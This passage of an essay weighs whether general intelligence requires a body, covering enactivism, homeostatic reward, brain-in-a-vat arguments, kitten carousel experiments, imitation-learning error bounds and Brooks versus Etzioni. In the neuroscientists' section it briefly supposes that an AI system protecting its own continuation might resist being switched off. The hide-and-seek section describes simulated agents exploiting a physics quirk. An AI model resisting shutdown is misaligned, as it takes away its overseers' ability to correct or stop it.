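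Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that self-production alone doesn't explain how an organism could treat one survivable condition as slightly worse than another, since an organism either produces itself or dies. It also has to notice that it is heading for trouble and do something about it, which he called adaptivity. Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke turned the two ideas into design principles in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009). An enactive system would have to generate its own identity as a system and regulate its interactions with the environment to stay within the limits of its survival. They thought sensors, motors and a closed loop were necessary but not sufficient, so connecting the player to a car wouldn't be enough.

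One reply is to give the machine something to maintain. In 2000 Di Paolo used simulated evolution to produce controllers that steered robots toward lights and kept the activity of their own artificial neurons within set limits. When a neuron's activity left those limits, its connections began to change. Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right light sensors, which evolution had not prepared them for. The robots turned away from the lights at first, but the swap pushed their neurons' activity outside the limits, and the resulting changes in connections could eventually lead them back to approaching lights.

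Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin showed in 2014 how to build a similar need into the rewards of reinforcement learning. In a simple version, let $h$ be a car's battery charge and $h^*$ the level it should have. The system's "drive" is the squared distance between them, and its reward at each step is the reduction in drive:

$$D(h) = (h^* - h)^2, \qquad r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1}).$$

If the target is 80%, adding ten points of charge gives a reward of 1,100 when the battery is at 20%, because the drive falls from 3,600 to 2,500. The reward is zero at 75% and −100 at 80%. The charging station is the same each time, but its value depends on the car's condition, much as the value of sugar depends on the bacterium's condition.

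Enactivists will answer that this only imitates a need, because an engineer chose the 80% target and the program, like Beaulieu and Kriegman's phone, survives a flat battery. The engineer's choice isn't decisive, since no organism chose its own need for sugar either. The point about survival is stronger, because nothing the program does keeps it in existence.

Suppose an engineer sets the program to erase itself whenever the battery runs flat. In a second car with an identical program, she pretends to do the same but leaves the erasure switched off. Until a battery runs flat, both programs receive the same inputs and follow the same policy, so they drive equally well and plan charging stops equally carefully. If real stakes are essential to intelligence, only the program that could be erased can be intelligent, but we couldn't tell which one that is from any task they perform before a battery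 runs flat. A defender of this view could say that stakes matter earlier because they shape what a system learns. But a simulated penalty can shape learning too, and it had the same effect in both cars.

The enactive argument seems to be about whether anything matters to a system, not how much the system can do. *Functional body and sentient body* distinguishes a weak claim from a strong one. The weak claim is that mental states depend on a body that moves and acts. The strong claim, which the paper defends, is that they depend on a body that also feels. A player connected to a car might meet the weak requirement, but there is no reason to think it meets the strong one. Someone who defines general intelligence by the range of tasks a system can do could accept the strong claim about minds and still expect AGI without a body.

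Stapleton argues in *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment* that artificial systems would need an inner bodily life to be cognitive "in the way that we are". This does not rule out systems that think in some other way. She also claims that the details of our physiology allow flexible behaviour with much less computation. If so, a system without a body might still achieve that flexibility with enough computing power.

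### New uses for an engine block

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman supply what the enactive argument lacks, a task that they say organisms can do and programs can't. The task is finding new uses for things, which they argue is part of general intelligence. An engine block belongs in a car, but it can also serve as a tractor's chassis or a paperweight, and its sharp corners can crack a coconut. Nobody can list all its uses in advance, because they depend on what else is around and what someone is trying to do. Nor can anyone deduce the next use from the earlier ones. Roli and colleagues infer that no algorithm can handle such uses, since they think an algorithm works only with possibilities that someone has already defined. Organisms can find them because they have goals of their own. On this view, AI as people now build it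 can't reach AGI.

A program doesn't need a complete list of uses, though it seems right that no such list exists. The driving player has three outputs with 256 values each, which gives about 16.8 million possible commands. Its designers fixed the commands without listing the manoeuvres that sequences of them can produce. Similarly, a robot arm that can lift and drop an engine block can already crack a coconut with it, even if nobody has thought of that use, and its program only has to discover that this works.

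In hide-and-seek experiments that OpenAI published in 2019, simulated players could move boxes and ramps. Some seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to look over the hiders' walls, which the researchers hadn't expected. The seekers could do this because the simulator let players push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the floor.

Roli and colleagues could reply that the seekers only found a possibility that the simulator already contained. That is true, and a good objection to learning only in simulators. If a programmer never made coconuts breakable, no player will learn to break one. But a robot in a real kitchen can drop something on a real coconut without being alive. The objection therefore supports learning in contact with the real world, but it doesn't show that self-maintenance has a special role.

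They also point out how hard the search can be. A robot trying to open a coconut gets no reward for noticing that an engine block has corners, or for lifting it, until the shell cracks, so trial and error could take a very long time. People shorten the search by using what they know about heavy and sharp things, and a system that had learned about such things from text or video could do the same. The search is therefore difficult but not impossible for an algorithm, though experiments are needed to show how well current systems do this with truly unfamiliar objects.

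### A vat that does a body's work

In *Embodiment or Envatment?*, Cosmelli and Thompson (2010) say that philosophers have never worked out what the vat would have to do in brain-in-a-vat thought experiments, which seem to show that a mind needs no body. Keeping a brain alive takes more than a steady supply of oxygen and sugar. When a group of neurons becomes active, nearby blood vessels have to deliver more blood to that spot. The brain also controls its own fuel by triggering the release of cortisol and adrenalin, which raise blood glucose, and the cortisol then acts back on the brain. Thinking suffers quickly when the blood supply falters, as it does when someone stands up too fast and feels dizzy.

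What the brain needs at any moment therefore depends on what it is doing. The vat would have to respond to the brain in detail, and the brain would have to regulate the vat, so an outside operator couldn't simply set the controls. Cosmelli and Thompson add that a brain generates much of its own activity and must interact with the outside world to help keep the organism alive. They define a body as a self-regulating system with its own internal processes that can sense and act on the outside world. By that definition, a working vat would be a body or, as they put it, "no vat at all".

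An obvious objection is that a mind can depend on something that isn't part of it. The fans in a data centre speed up when the processors work harder, and the processors would fail without them, but the fans do none of the calculating. The philosopher Ned Block has made this kind of objection to enactive accounts of consciousness, arguing that the rest of the body may keep the brain going but the brain alone produces experience.

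Cosmelli and Thompson reply that nobody yet knows where to draw this line in a living brain. Everything in it affects everything else, so which cause looks most important depends on what one is trying to explain. If the brain processes behind consciousness couldn't occur without a body, they see reason to count the body as part of what consciousness is. They offer this as a default assumption until evidence overturns it. But if nobody can draw the line, that is as much a problem for their view as for Block's, though it is a good reason to stop treating the brain in a vat as proof that a mind needs no body.

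Suppose a brain in a vat played the driving game. The game would send it pictures and receive three numbers, but this exchange would supply only a tiny part of what the brain needs. Another machine would have to do the work of the heart, lungs and glands. If Cosmelli and Thompson are right, that machine would be much of a body, so the brain would not be a clear example of a bodiless player. The same applies to Dennett's narrator after his radio links fail, because the vat in Houston still keeps his brain alive.

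A program that plays the game stays unchanged in memory if someone unplugs the game, and it can continue a month later. Its computer needs power and cooling, but engineers designed it so that these affect how long its calculations take and not their results. The boundary is therefore clear in a computer, and an argument based on the difficulty of finding it in a brain doesn't apply. The argument would apply to a software copy of a human brain. The programmers would probably have to simulate blood flow and hormones as well, and the copied mind would then have a simulated body.

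Cosmelli and Thompson are also writing about consciousness. In a follow-up, *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2012) ask whether the body belongs to the smallest system that could produce conscious experience. Even if they are right that it does in people, a program with no experience could still plan journeys and prove theorems.

### Advice from neuroscientists

Some neuroscientists think that an inner bodily life would make AI more capable. On 1 April 2026, the journal *Neuron* published a paper on this by a team from the University of Southern California (USC), the University of California, Los Angeles, and Google DeepMind. McNulty (2026) describes the paper for USC in *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world*. The same five researchers had set out their case in a preprint, *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues,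 2025).

Kadambi and colleagues distinguish external embodiment, in which a system interacts with its surroundings, from internal embodiment, in which it tracks and regulates its own inner state. In people, that state includes hunger, temperature and blood sugar. They say AI research has concentrated on the external kind. When a guest asks "Where is the salt?", people consider where they are sitting, how to reach the salt and what the guest wants. Kadambi and colleagues think that a language model has none of this and only matches patterns.

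Their evidence about AI comes from models of 2024 and 2025. People easily recognize a human figure from a few dots marking its joints. Gemini 2.0 failed even when the researchers exaggerated the positions of the limbs, and one model mistook a slightly rotated figure for a constellation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, but a small rotation could still cause errors. Models also did poorly on several tests of spatial reasoning and of how objects can be used.

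These results show that the models of the time were weak at seeing and spatial reasoning, but not that a missing inner life was the cause. Gemini improved from one version to the next without acquiring hunger or anything like it, and Kadambi and colleagues themselves expect more training and better designs to overcome such limitations. They also cite findings that some brain areas are active both when people perform an action and when they watch someone else perform it. This is evidence about how people recognize actions, but another system could recognize them differently.

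Kadambi and colleagues recommend giving language models simulated inner states to regulate, and developing new tests of how well the models do it. They say nobody has yet applied internal embodiment in the biological sense to such models, so there is no direct evidence that it would help. The nearest evidence comes from much simpler reinforcement-learning programs. In one study they describe, such programs helped one another only when the researchers had linked their inner states, so that one program's need affected the other's.

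Kadambi also expects safety benefits. She told McNulty that today's AI systems have "no built-in costs or disincentives", whereas organisms have to avoid risks to survive. A system with something to protect could well be more cautious, but if it is trying to keep itself going, it might also resist being switched off. The safety benefit therefore depends on what the system is protecting.

The recommendation challenges bodiless intelligence less than the word "body" suggests. According to McNulty, the team wants engineers to simulate what inner states do for human reasoning and behaviour, not to copy human neurobiology. A program in a data centre could keep track of its own uncertainty and limited resources without a biological or robotic body. If that counts as internal embodiment, the team's proposal is one way to build a general intelligence without a physical body.

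*What General Intelligence Requires*, a preprint of July 2026, comes to a more cautious conclusion from much of the same literature. Its author, Subhomoy Bakshi, is a lawyer who draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics to list 23 things that general intelligence requires, including embodiment. He cites patients who can still reason logically but make poor decisions because they no longer receive certain signals from their bodies. Yet he judges that the strong claim, that a disembodied system can't be generally intelligent, "goes beyond the available evidence". He defends the moderate claim that embodied experience provides cognitive structures that training on language alone can't.

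This is one person's assessment, not a systematic review, but it is significant because it comes from someone who considers the body important. It is also hard to reconcile with his list, which includes only what any general intelligence would need, not what humans happen to have. If the evidence doesn't show that a disembodied system must fall short, including embodiment isn't yet justified. The moderate claim also leaves open whether pictures, recordings or practice in a simulator could provide the missing structures, because none of these is language alone.

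Bakshi raises one objection that does apply to robots that contain language models. A child handles cups before learning the word "cup", but these robots start with a model trained on text and images from the internet and learn to move afterwards. He calls this an inversion of human development, and argues that putting such a model in a robot doesn't reproduce the role of bodily experience in forming human concepts. The driving player is closer to the human order, since it learns to act first and may never learn a word. It is unknown whether the order affects what a system can eventually do.

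### A mathematical argument against any AGI

The most sweeping argument doesn't mention a body at all. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), claim that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, in much the way that a perpetual motion machine is impossible for physical ones. They think no machine will match even a crow. In brief, they argue:

1. The only way to build an AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
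2. This would require a mathematical model that predicts how they behave.
3. The brain and nervous system are a complex system, and no such model of a complex system is possible.

Therefore AGI is impossible.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) replies that this shows at most a practical impossibility. "We can't" may mean that nobody knows how to do something, or that it would involve a contradiction. Alan Turing proved the second kind of impossibility for a program that could tell whether any given program would ever stop. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof. They examine existing methods in detail and find that none can model a complex system adequately, then cite physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that anyone ever would. Rapaport answers that scientists before Newton and Leibniz might have said something similar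 about the problems that calculus later solved.

He also doubts that an AGI would need such a model. Its designers want something that does what the brain does, and there may be other ways to do it. Nobody had to model a pilot's brain to build Swift. People also get by with an incomplete picture of the world. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that only mathematical proof can give, but Rapaport points out that human drivers don't have it either. The cars would only need to have fewer serious accidents than people do.

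Landgrebe and Smith argue that even approximate models fail, because their predictions drift away from reality exponentially fast. This is less of a problem for a controller in a closed loop. Suppose the error in predicting a car's position starts at one centimetre and doubles every second. After ten seconds without a new measurement, the error is over ten metres. But a player that receives twenty pictures a second can measure the position again after a twentieth of a second, when the error has grown by only about 3.5%. Frequent measurement doesn't help with decisions whose effects appear only years later. A general intelligence would have to make some of those, but people also make them without being able to predict the results exactly.

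If Landgrebe and Smith were right, a robot would be no more capable of general intelligence than a program in a data centre, because both run on software. Their argument therefore gives no reason to think that a body would help.

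## What a body is useful for

Even if having a body is not part of being intelligent, a learner might need one to become intelligent, or might learn faster with one. The best-known evidence that a learner needs a body comes from an experiment on kittens.

### The kittens on the carousel

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day that they spent in pairs on a lit carousel. One kitten walked, and a mechanism carried the other through the same movements, so both saw much the same scenes. After eight weeks, Held and Hein tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath one side and far below the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the apparent drop from the shallow side, but the carried kittens showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that animals need to move themselves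 to develop visual skills.

Being carried may have made the kittens passive. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a follow-up that tested this. Each kitten saw with one eye while walking and with the other while being carried. It later passed the cliff test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other, although its legs and temperament were the same both times.

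Both kittens on the carousel had living bodies, so the experiment can't show what happens to a learner without one. The carried kitten lacked control over what it saw. If that was what mattered, the result supports learning in a closed loop, where the learner's actions change what it sees next. A game provides such a loop, unlike recordings that a system only watches.

Other researchers had trouble replicating the result. One team let some kittens drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch, and let others watch toy cars race around a track. None of these kittens could walk during the sessions, but they could all judge depth on the cliff. Kittens that had seen as much light but had less to hold their attention could not. The team concluded that attention mattered more than walking. The go-cart kittens resemble the game player, since they controlled a vehicle through a very simple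 interface. The kittens watching toy cars are harder to explain if control is essential, but Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, point out that they could still move their heads and eyes.

Held's team also studied people wearing prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. The wearers adapted if they walked around, but not if they moved in a wheelchair, whether an experimenter pushed it or they controlled it themselves. The team concluded that people have to practise the particular behaviour that needs adjusting, in this case walking. The driving player meets this condition, because it practises with the same three outputs it will use in the car. But the finding suggests that a lot of driving might teach a system little about walking.

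Other teams found that passive movement worked as well as active movement, or that people adapted without moving at all. By the 1970s, most researchers seem to have agreed that moving oneself helps but isn't essential. The psychologist Irvin Rock said active movement was important "only because it allows for certain kinds of information to be registered". Bermejo and colleagues disagree, because they think people must be active to learn to perceive, and that this activity is both a cause of the learning and part of it. But the activity can be mostly invisible, as when a patient who is almost completely paralysed learns to use a brain-computer interface. On their view, then, a learner doesn't need a body that moves, but the activity must give the learner its own standard of success.

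Neuroscientists have since built a version of the carousel in virtual reality. A mouse with its head held still runs on a large ball in front of a screen. In *Visuomotor coupling shapes a sensorimotor circuit in mouse Cortex*, Attinger (2017) reared some mice with pictures that matched their running and others with pictures that changed at random. Part of the visual cortex developed normally only when the pictures matched. Widmer et al. (2022) found that mice raised without this match lack the usual brain response to a mismatch between movement and vision, and develop it only after they first experience normal feedback.

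These mice had real legs but learned to see in a very simple simulated world. According to *The locus coeruleus broadcasts prediction errors across the cortex*, such mice can move only forwards and backwards, and a given amount of running always moves the picture by the same amount. This gives them far less variety than a mouse running freely, and a game with one car and one kind of road would have the same weakness.

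Random pictures take away both the mouse's control and any regular pattern it could learn. Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to separate these two factors with 35 pairs of blindfolded people. Each person held a device that turned the distance to an object into vibration. Both devices were attached to one bar, so when one person moved it, the other person's hand moved too and felt the same vibrations. Their task was to say which of two objects was wider. The researchers found no evidence that the person in control perceived the objects better. This was only a pilot study of adults, several of whom said they had used strategies that didn't rely on spatial perception, but the result fits Rock's view that acting helps because of the information it provides.

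### Finding out what causes what

Held thought that an animal had to take account of its own motor commands to tell the changes it causes from those that would have happened anyway. Acting can similarly help a learner tell a cause from a correlation.

Suppose a learner studies recordings of 10,000 car trips, 2,000 of them in rain. Cars skid on 10% of wet trips and 1% of dry ones. Drivers use their wipers on 90% of wet trips and, to clean the windscreen, on 5% of dry ones. The wipers have no effect on skidding, but cars in the recordings skid more often on trips with wipers because those trips are mostly in rain. If the learner instead makes 10,000 trips in the same weather and tosses a coin each time to decide whether to use the wipers, the car skids about equally often with and without them.

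| | Trips | Skids | Skid rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching, wipers on | 2,200 | 184 | 8.4% |
| Watching, wipers off | 7,800 | 96 | 1.2% |
| Acting at random, wipers on | 5,000 | 140 | 2.8% |
| Acting at random, wipers off | 5,000 | 140 | 2.8% |

If the recordings include the weather, the watcher can compare wet trips with other wet trips and reach the right answer. Using a coin flip to decide when to turn on the wipers works even if nobody has thought of the weather, because it makes wiper use independent of every other cause. Acting without the coin wouldn't help, because a learner that turned on its wipers whenever it rained would produce the same misleading figures as the human drivers.

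The learner needs the results of the experiment, but it doesn't have to run the experiment itself. It could read the last two rows of the table in a report. It could also run the experiment in a driving game, where 280 skids harm nobody, but it would learn only what causes skids in the game. Somebody must have acted in the physical world, either to collect the results or to build an accurate simulator.

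### Mistakes that an expert never makes

Acting also shows a learner the consequences of its own mistakes. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how much this can matter for a program that learns by copying an expert.

Suppose the expert always gives the same command in the same situation, and the program gives a different one with probability $e$ at each step of the expert's route. Each step costs 1 if it goes badly and 0 if it goes well. The chance that the program has made a mistake by step $t$ is at most $te$. A mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where the recordings are no guide. In the worst case, every later step then goes badly too. Over $T$ steps, the expected extra cost is at most

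$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} te = \frac{e\,T(T+1)}{2},$$

which grows with the square of $T$. The usual way to state the bound is the slightly larger $eT^2$.

With $T = 100$ and $e = 0.001$, $eT^2$ is 10, so the program could do badly on as many as 10 of the 100 steps, even though it copies the expert correctly 99.9% of the time. The exact sum is about 5. At twenty commands a second, 100 steps is five seconds of driving. After fifty seconds, or 1,000 steps, $eT^2$ is 1,000, so the program could do badly on every step.

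One remedy is to let the program drive while it is still learning and have the expert correct it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, introduced a widely used version called DAgger. The program starts by copying the expert, then drives by itself and records the situations it gets into. The expert then gives the correct action for each one. The program adds these answers to its data, retrains and drives again.

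After enough rounds, $e$ can describe how often the program errs in the situations it meets itself. Let $u$ be the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. The extra cost is at most $euT$. If the expert can recover at once, $u$ is 1 and the bound is 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier one. If recovery takes five bad steps, the bound is 0.5. But if the first mistake sends the car over a cliff, $u$ is 100 and the bound is 10 again. The improvement therefore requires that mistakes can be corrected and that the program can learn the expert's corrections. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) also links the change from quadratic to linear growth to favourable problems.

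These limits describe the worst case, and copying often works much better than they suggest. Still, they help explain why comma.ai's policy trained only on recordings failed most of its lane tests. They also explain why Bewley's team pushed their simulated car off course while the automatic driver steered. This produced examples of recovery, which a perfect drive would not contain.

The learner has to act, see where its actions lead and get corrections, but it can do all this in a game, without a physical body. Ross and Bagnell tested their methods on the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, where a person provided the expert driving, and on *Mario Bros.* The methods took pictures from the games as input.

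### Legs that need no program

A body can also do work that a computer would otherwise have to do. The standard example is the passive walking machine, which the engineer Tad McGeer described in 1990. It is a set of legs that walks down a gentle slope, powered by gravity, with no computer to time its steps. Each leg swings forward like a pendulum. A uniform leg of length $L$ that swings freely from the hip takes

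$$\pi\sqrt{\frac{2L}{3g}}$$

seconds for one swing, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a leg one metre long, this is about 0.8 seconds. The length of the leg sets the rhythm that a program might otherwise have to calculate.

The machine can also correct small disturbances. In a simple model with stiff legs, the slope adds the same amount of energy $E$ at every step, and the impact of the foot removes a fixed fraction of the total. If $K_n$ is the energy of movement just after step $n$, and a fraction $c$ survives each impact, then

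$$K_{n+1} = c\,(K_n + E).$$

If the legs are 30 degrees apart when the foot lands and nearly all the weight is at the hip, $c$ is 0.75. With $E$ at 4 joules, the machine settles at 12 joules. If a push adds 8 joules, 6 of those are left after one step and fewer than 2 after five. The machine slows down to its normal pace without measuring its speed. It can recover from a slowdown in the same way, provided it still has enough energy to swing over its standing leg.

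Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, states as a general principle that a robot's intelligence comes from its sensors and its physical connection to the world as well as from its computer. His laboratory's robots Tom and Jerry were toy cars that wandered around, avoided obstacles and followed moving objects without hitting them. Each had four sensors that could detect only whether something was near. The builders set each sensor to respond at a particular distance, so the program never had to calculate distances, and all of it fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates.

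This is a good reason to give a robot a well-designed body, but it is weaker evidence that intelligence needs a body, since more computing power could do the same work. A simulator can also simulate legs that swing like pendulums. McGeer's walkers could do little except walk downhill.

The walking machine complicates the claim that a controller already has a skill before anyone connects it to a machine. If a controller relies on the legs to set the rhythm, part of the skill is in the legs, and the controller loses that part when an engineer connects it to heavier or shorter ones. Similarly, the front wheels of most cars tend to straighten by themselves after a bend. A player that learned to rely on this in the game would come out of bends badly in a car whose steering motor held the wheels in place.

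### Mobile robots or software robots

Brooks wanted to base all AI research on robots. His paper *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) proposed the "physical grounding hypothesis", which says that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world. Under this hypothesis, the system has to get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action. He argued that a real robot exposes every short cut its designers take. For example, someone who writes a program that reasons about boxes and bananas has already decided that the world consists of those objects, whereas a robot with a camera has to find them.

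Brooks also appealed to evolution. Single cells appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago and fish about 550 million years ago, so more than four-fifths of the history of life came before fish. By his figures, humans in roughly their present form arrived 2.5 million years ago and invented writing less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that language and reasoning are fairly simple once an animal can move around, sense its surroundings and stay alive.

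This argument contains a claim about difficulty and a claim about order. The time evolution took is only a rough guide to difficulty, since evolution wasn't directed at producing writing. Even so, Brooks seems to have been largely right that perceiving and moving are harder for machines than they look. Language models write fluently, but those tested on delivering butter with a simple robot mostly failed. Language models also count against his claim about order, because they learned to use language before they could control anything. Brooks considered whether researchers could skip the early stages and start with symbols, but he rejected the idea because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own. That was reasonable in 1990, but those robots are little evidence about systems that learn from vast amounts of text. Such systems do benefit from the evolution of the people who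 wrote the text.

Oren Etzioni answered Brooks in 1993 with *Intelligence without Robots*. He argued that robotics is "neither necessary nor sufficient", even for studying complete agents in real environments. An operating system or a database is a real environment too. Building and testing a software robot, or "softbot", takes less money and expertise than building a physical one. It also lets researchers work on planning without solving problems of vision and movement that Etzioni considered peripheral.

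*A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a working example. The softbot used file transfer, email and other commands to act, and directory and search services to sense. A user could ask it to send a document to someone, giving only the person's surname and university. The softbot looked up everyone there with that name and asked the user to choose if it found several. If one service was down, it tried another. Like a robot, it had to act on incomplete information in a world that changed without warning.

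Etzioni and Weld call software environments "readily available, economically important, and real", in contrast to simulated worlds. If the user tells the softbot to free some disk space and it deletes files that nobody has backed up, those files are lost. When a player crashes a car in a game, someone can restart the level. Etzioni's case for software therefore doesn't automatically extend to games. It supports Ma and Narayanan's example of an agent that earns money online more directly than the driving player.

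Brooks had already said that typed input and output are "not physically grounded". The softbot received information as names and addresses that people had put into words, so it never had to find a person in a picture. Etzioni saw this as avoiding a side issue, while Brooks thought it avoided the main problem. They disagreed about which part of intelligence researchers should study first, and an experiment with one softbot or one robot couldn't settle that. Etzioni's argument shows that a system can face real consequences and uncertainty without a physical body, but not that it could learn physical skills that way.

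### Valuable but not necessary

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel took a position between the two. In *Post-Embodied AI* (2004), he calls embodiment "valuable but not necessary" for AGI, but thinks it would be foolish to try to build an AGI entirely without a body because of the effort needed to teach it.

People know far more about everyday things than they can easily put into words. They know how the bitterness of an apple changes as it ripens, and they recognize many ways for one thing to be "in" another. Cyc, a project to write common sense down in formal logic, had listed 14 meanings of "in" and more than a million facts, but Goertzel thought it fell far short of what a small child knows. A system with a body could learn much of this from examples. Controlling a body would also give it practice in planning on several time scales, and a model of its physical self would prepare it to model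 its own mind. He thought a system could learn each of these things in other ways, but that having a body would let it learn them together.

Goertzel also objected to relying on a body alone. A system might be told that if Ben gives Izabela a ball, she then has it. It would still have to learn that Ben no longer has the ball, whereas if he gives her a cold, he may still have the cold. A system told the basic rule could learn such exceptions from experience more easily than one that had to discover everything for itself. He therefore recommended combining a body with conversation and prepared knowledge. The body could be partly virtual. His own project had just begun to give its system a simulated body, because engineering problems tend to stall work on real robots, though he also wanted real sensory data.

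Part of his case has weakened. Goertzel expected teaching by conversation to be painfully slow, and he thought learning common sense from ordinary text was circular, because a system needs common sense to understand the text. Language models got around this by learning to predict enormous amounts of it, and they can now explain the difference between giving someone a ball and giving someone a cold. For knowledge people have often written about, a body therefore saves less effort than it seemed to in 2004. His case remains stronger for knowledge people rarely write down, such as how hard to grip a ripe apple. Even there, a body's practical advantage depends on cost, and good enough recordings or simulators could reduce it.

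### A fact about people or about all minds

In an online discussion, Richard Kennaway objected more bluntly to the case for bodies. He accepted that people think partly with their bodies, for example by pointing at things or using their surroundings as a memory. But in his view, people who conclude that an AI must have a body mistake a superficial fact about the intelligences we have observed for a fact about how any intelligence must work. He said one could argue in the same way that an AI must live in a society, have a language or grow up from infancy, since people do all of these. Another participant compared this with flight, since birds flap their wings to fly but aeroplanes don't.

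So far, the best-supported contributions of a body to intelligence are control over one's inputs, the chance to experiment, and experience of one's own mistakes. A system can get all of these in a virtual world or a real software environment. People who think a body is necessary usually reply that humans are the only general intelligences we know of, which Brooks calls an "existence proof". That makes copying humans sensible, but it doesn't show which of their features are necessary. Singling out the body requires evidence about what it contributes.

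Kennaway also argued that embodied AI had been popular since the 1980s and would have produced more than toys by then if it worked. Someone answered that the same could be said of AGI as a whole. Kennaway replied that embodied AI is one particular approach, so its failures are more informative. That is fair, but slow progress is weak evidence against embodied AI, because the motors, batteries and sensors it depends on may have held it back, rather than the idea itself.

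Language, one item on his list, turned out to be extremely useful to AI, although nobody had shown that every mind needs it. A fact about people can be a good guide to what to build even if it isn't true of all minds. Bodies may be useful in the same way, especially for systems that have to do physical work.
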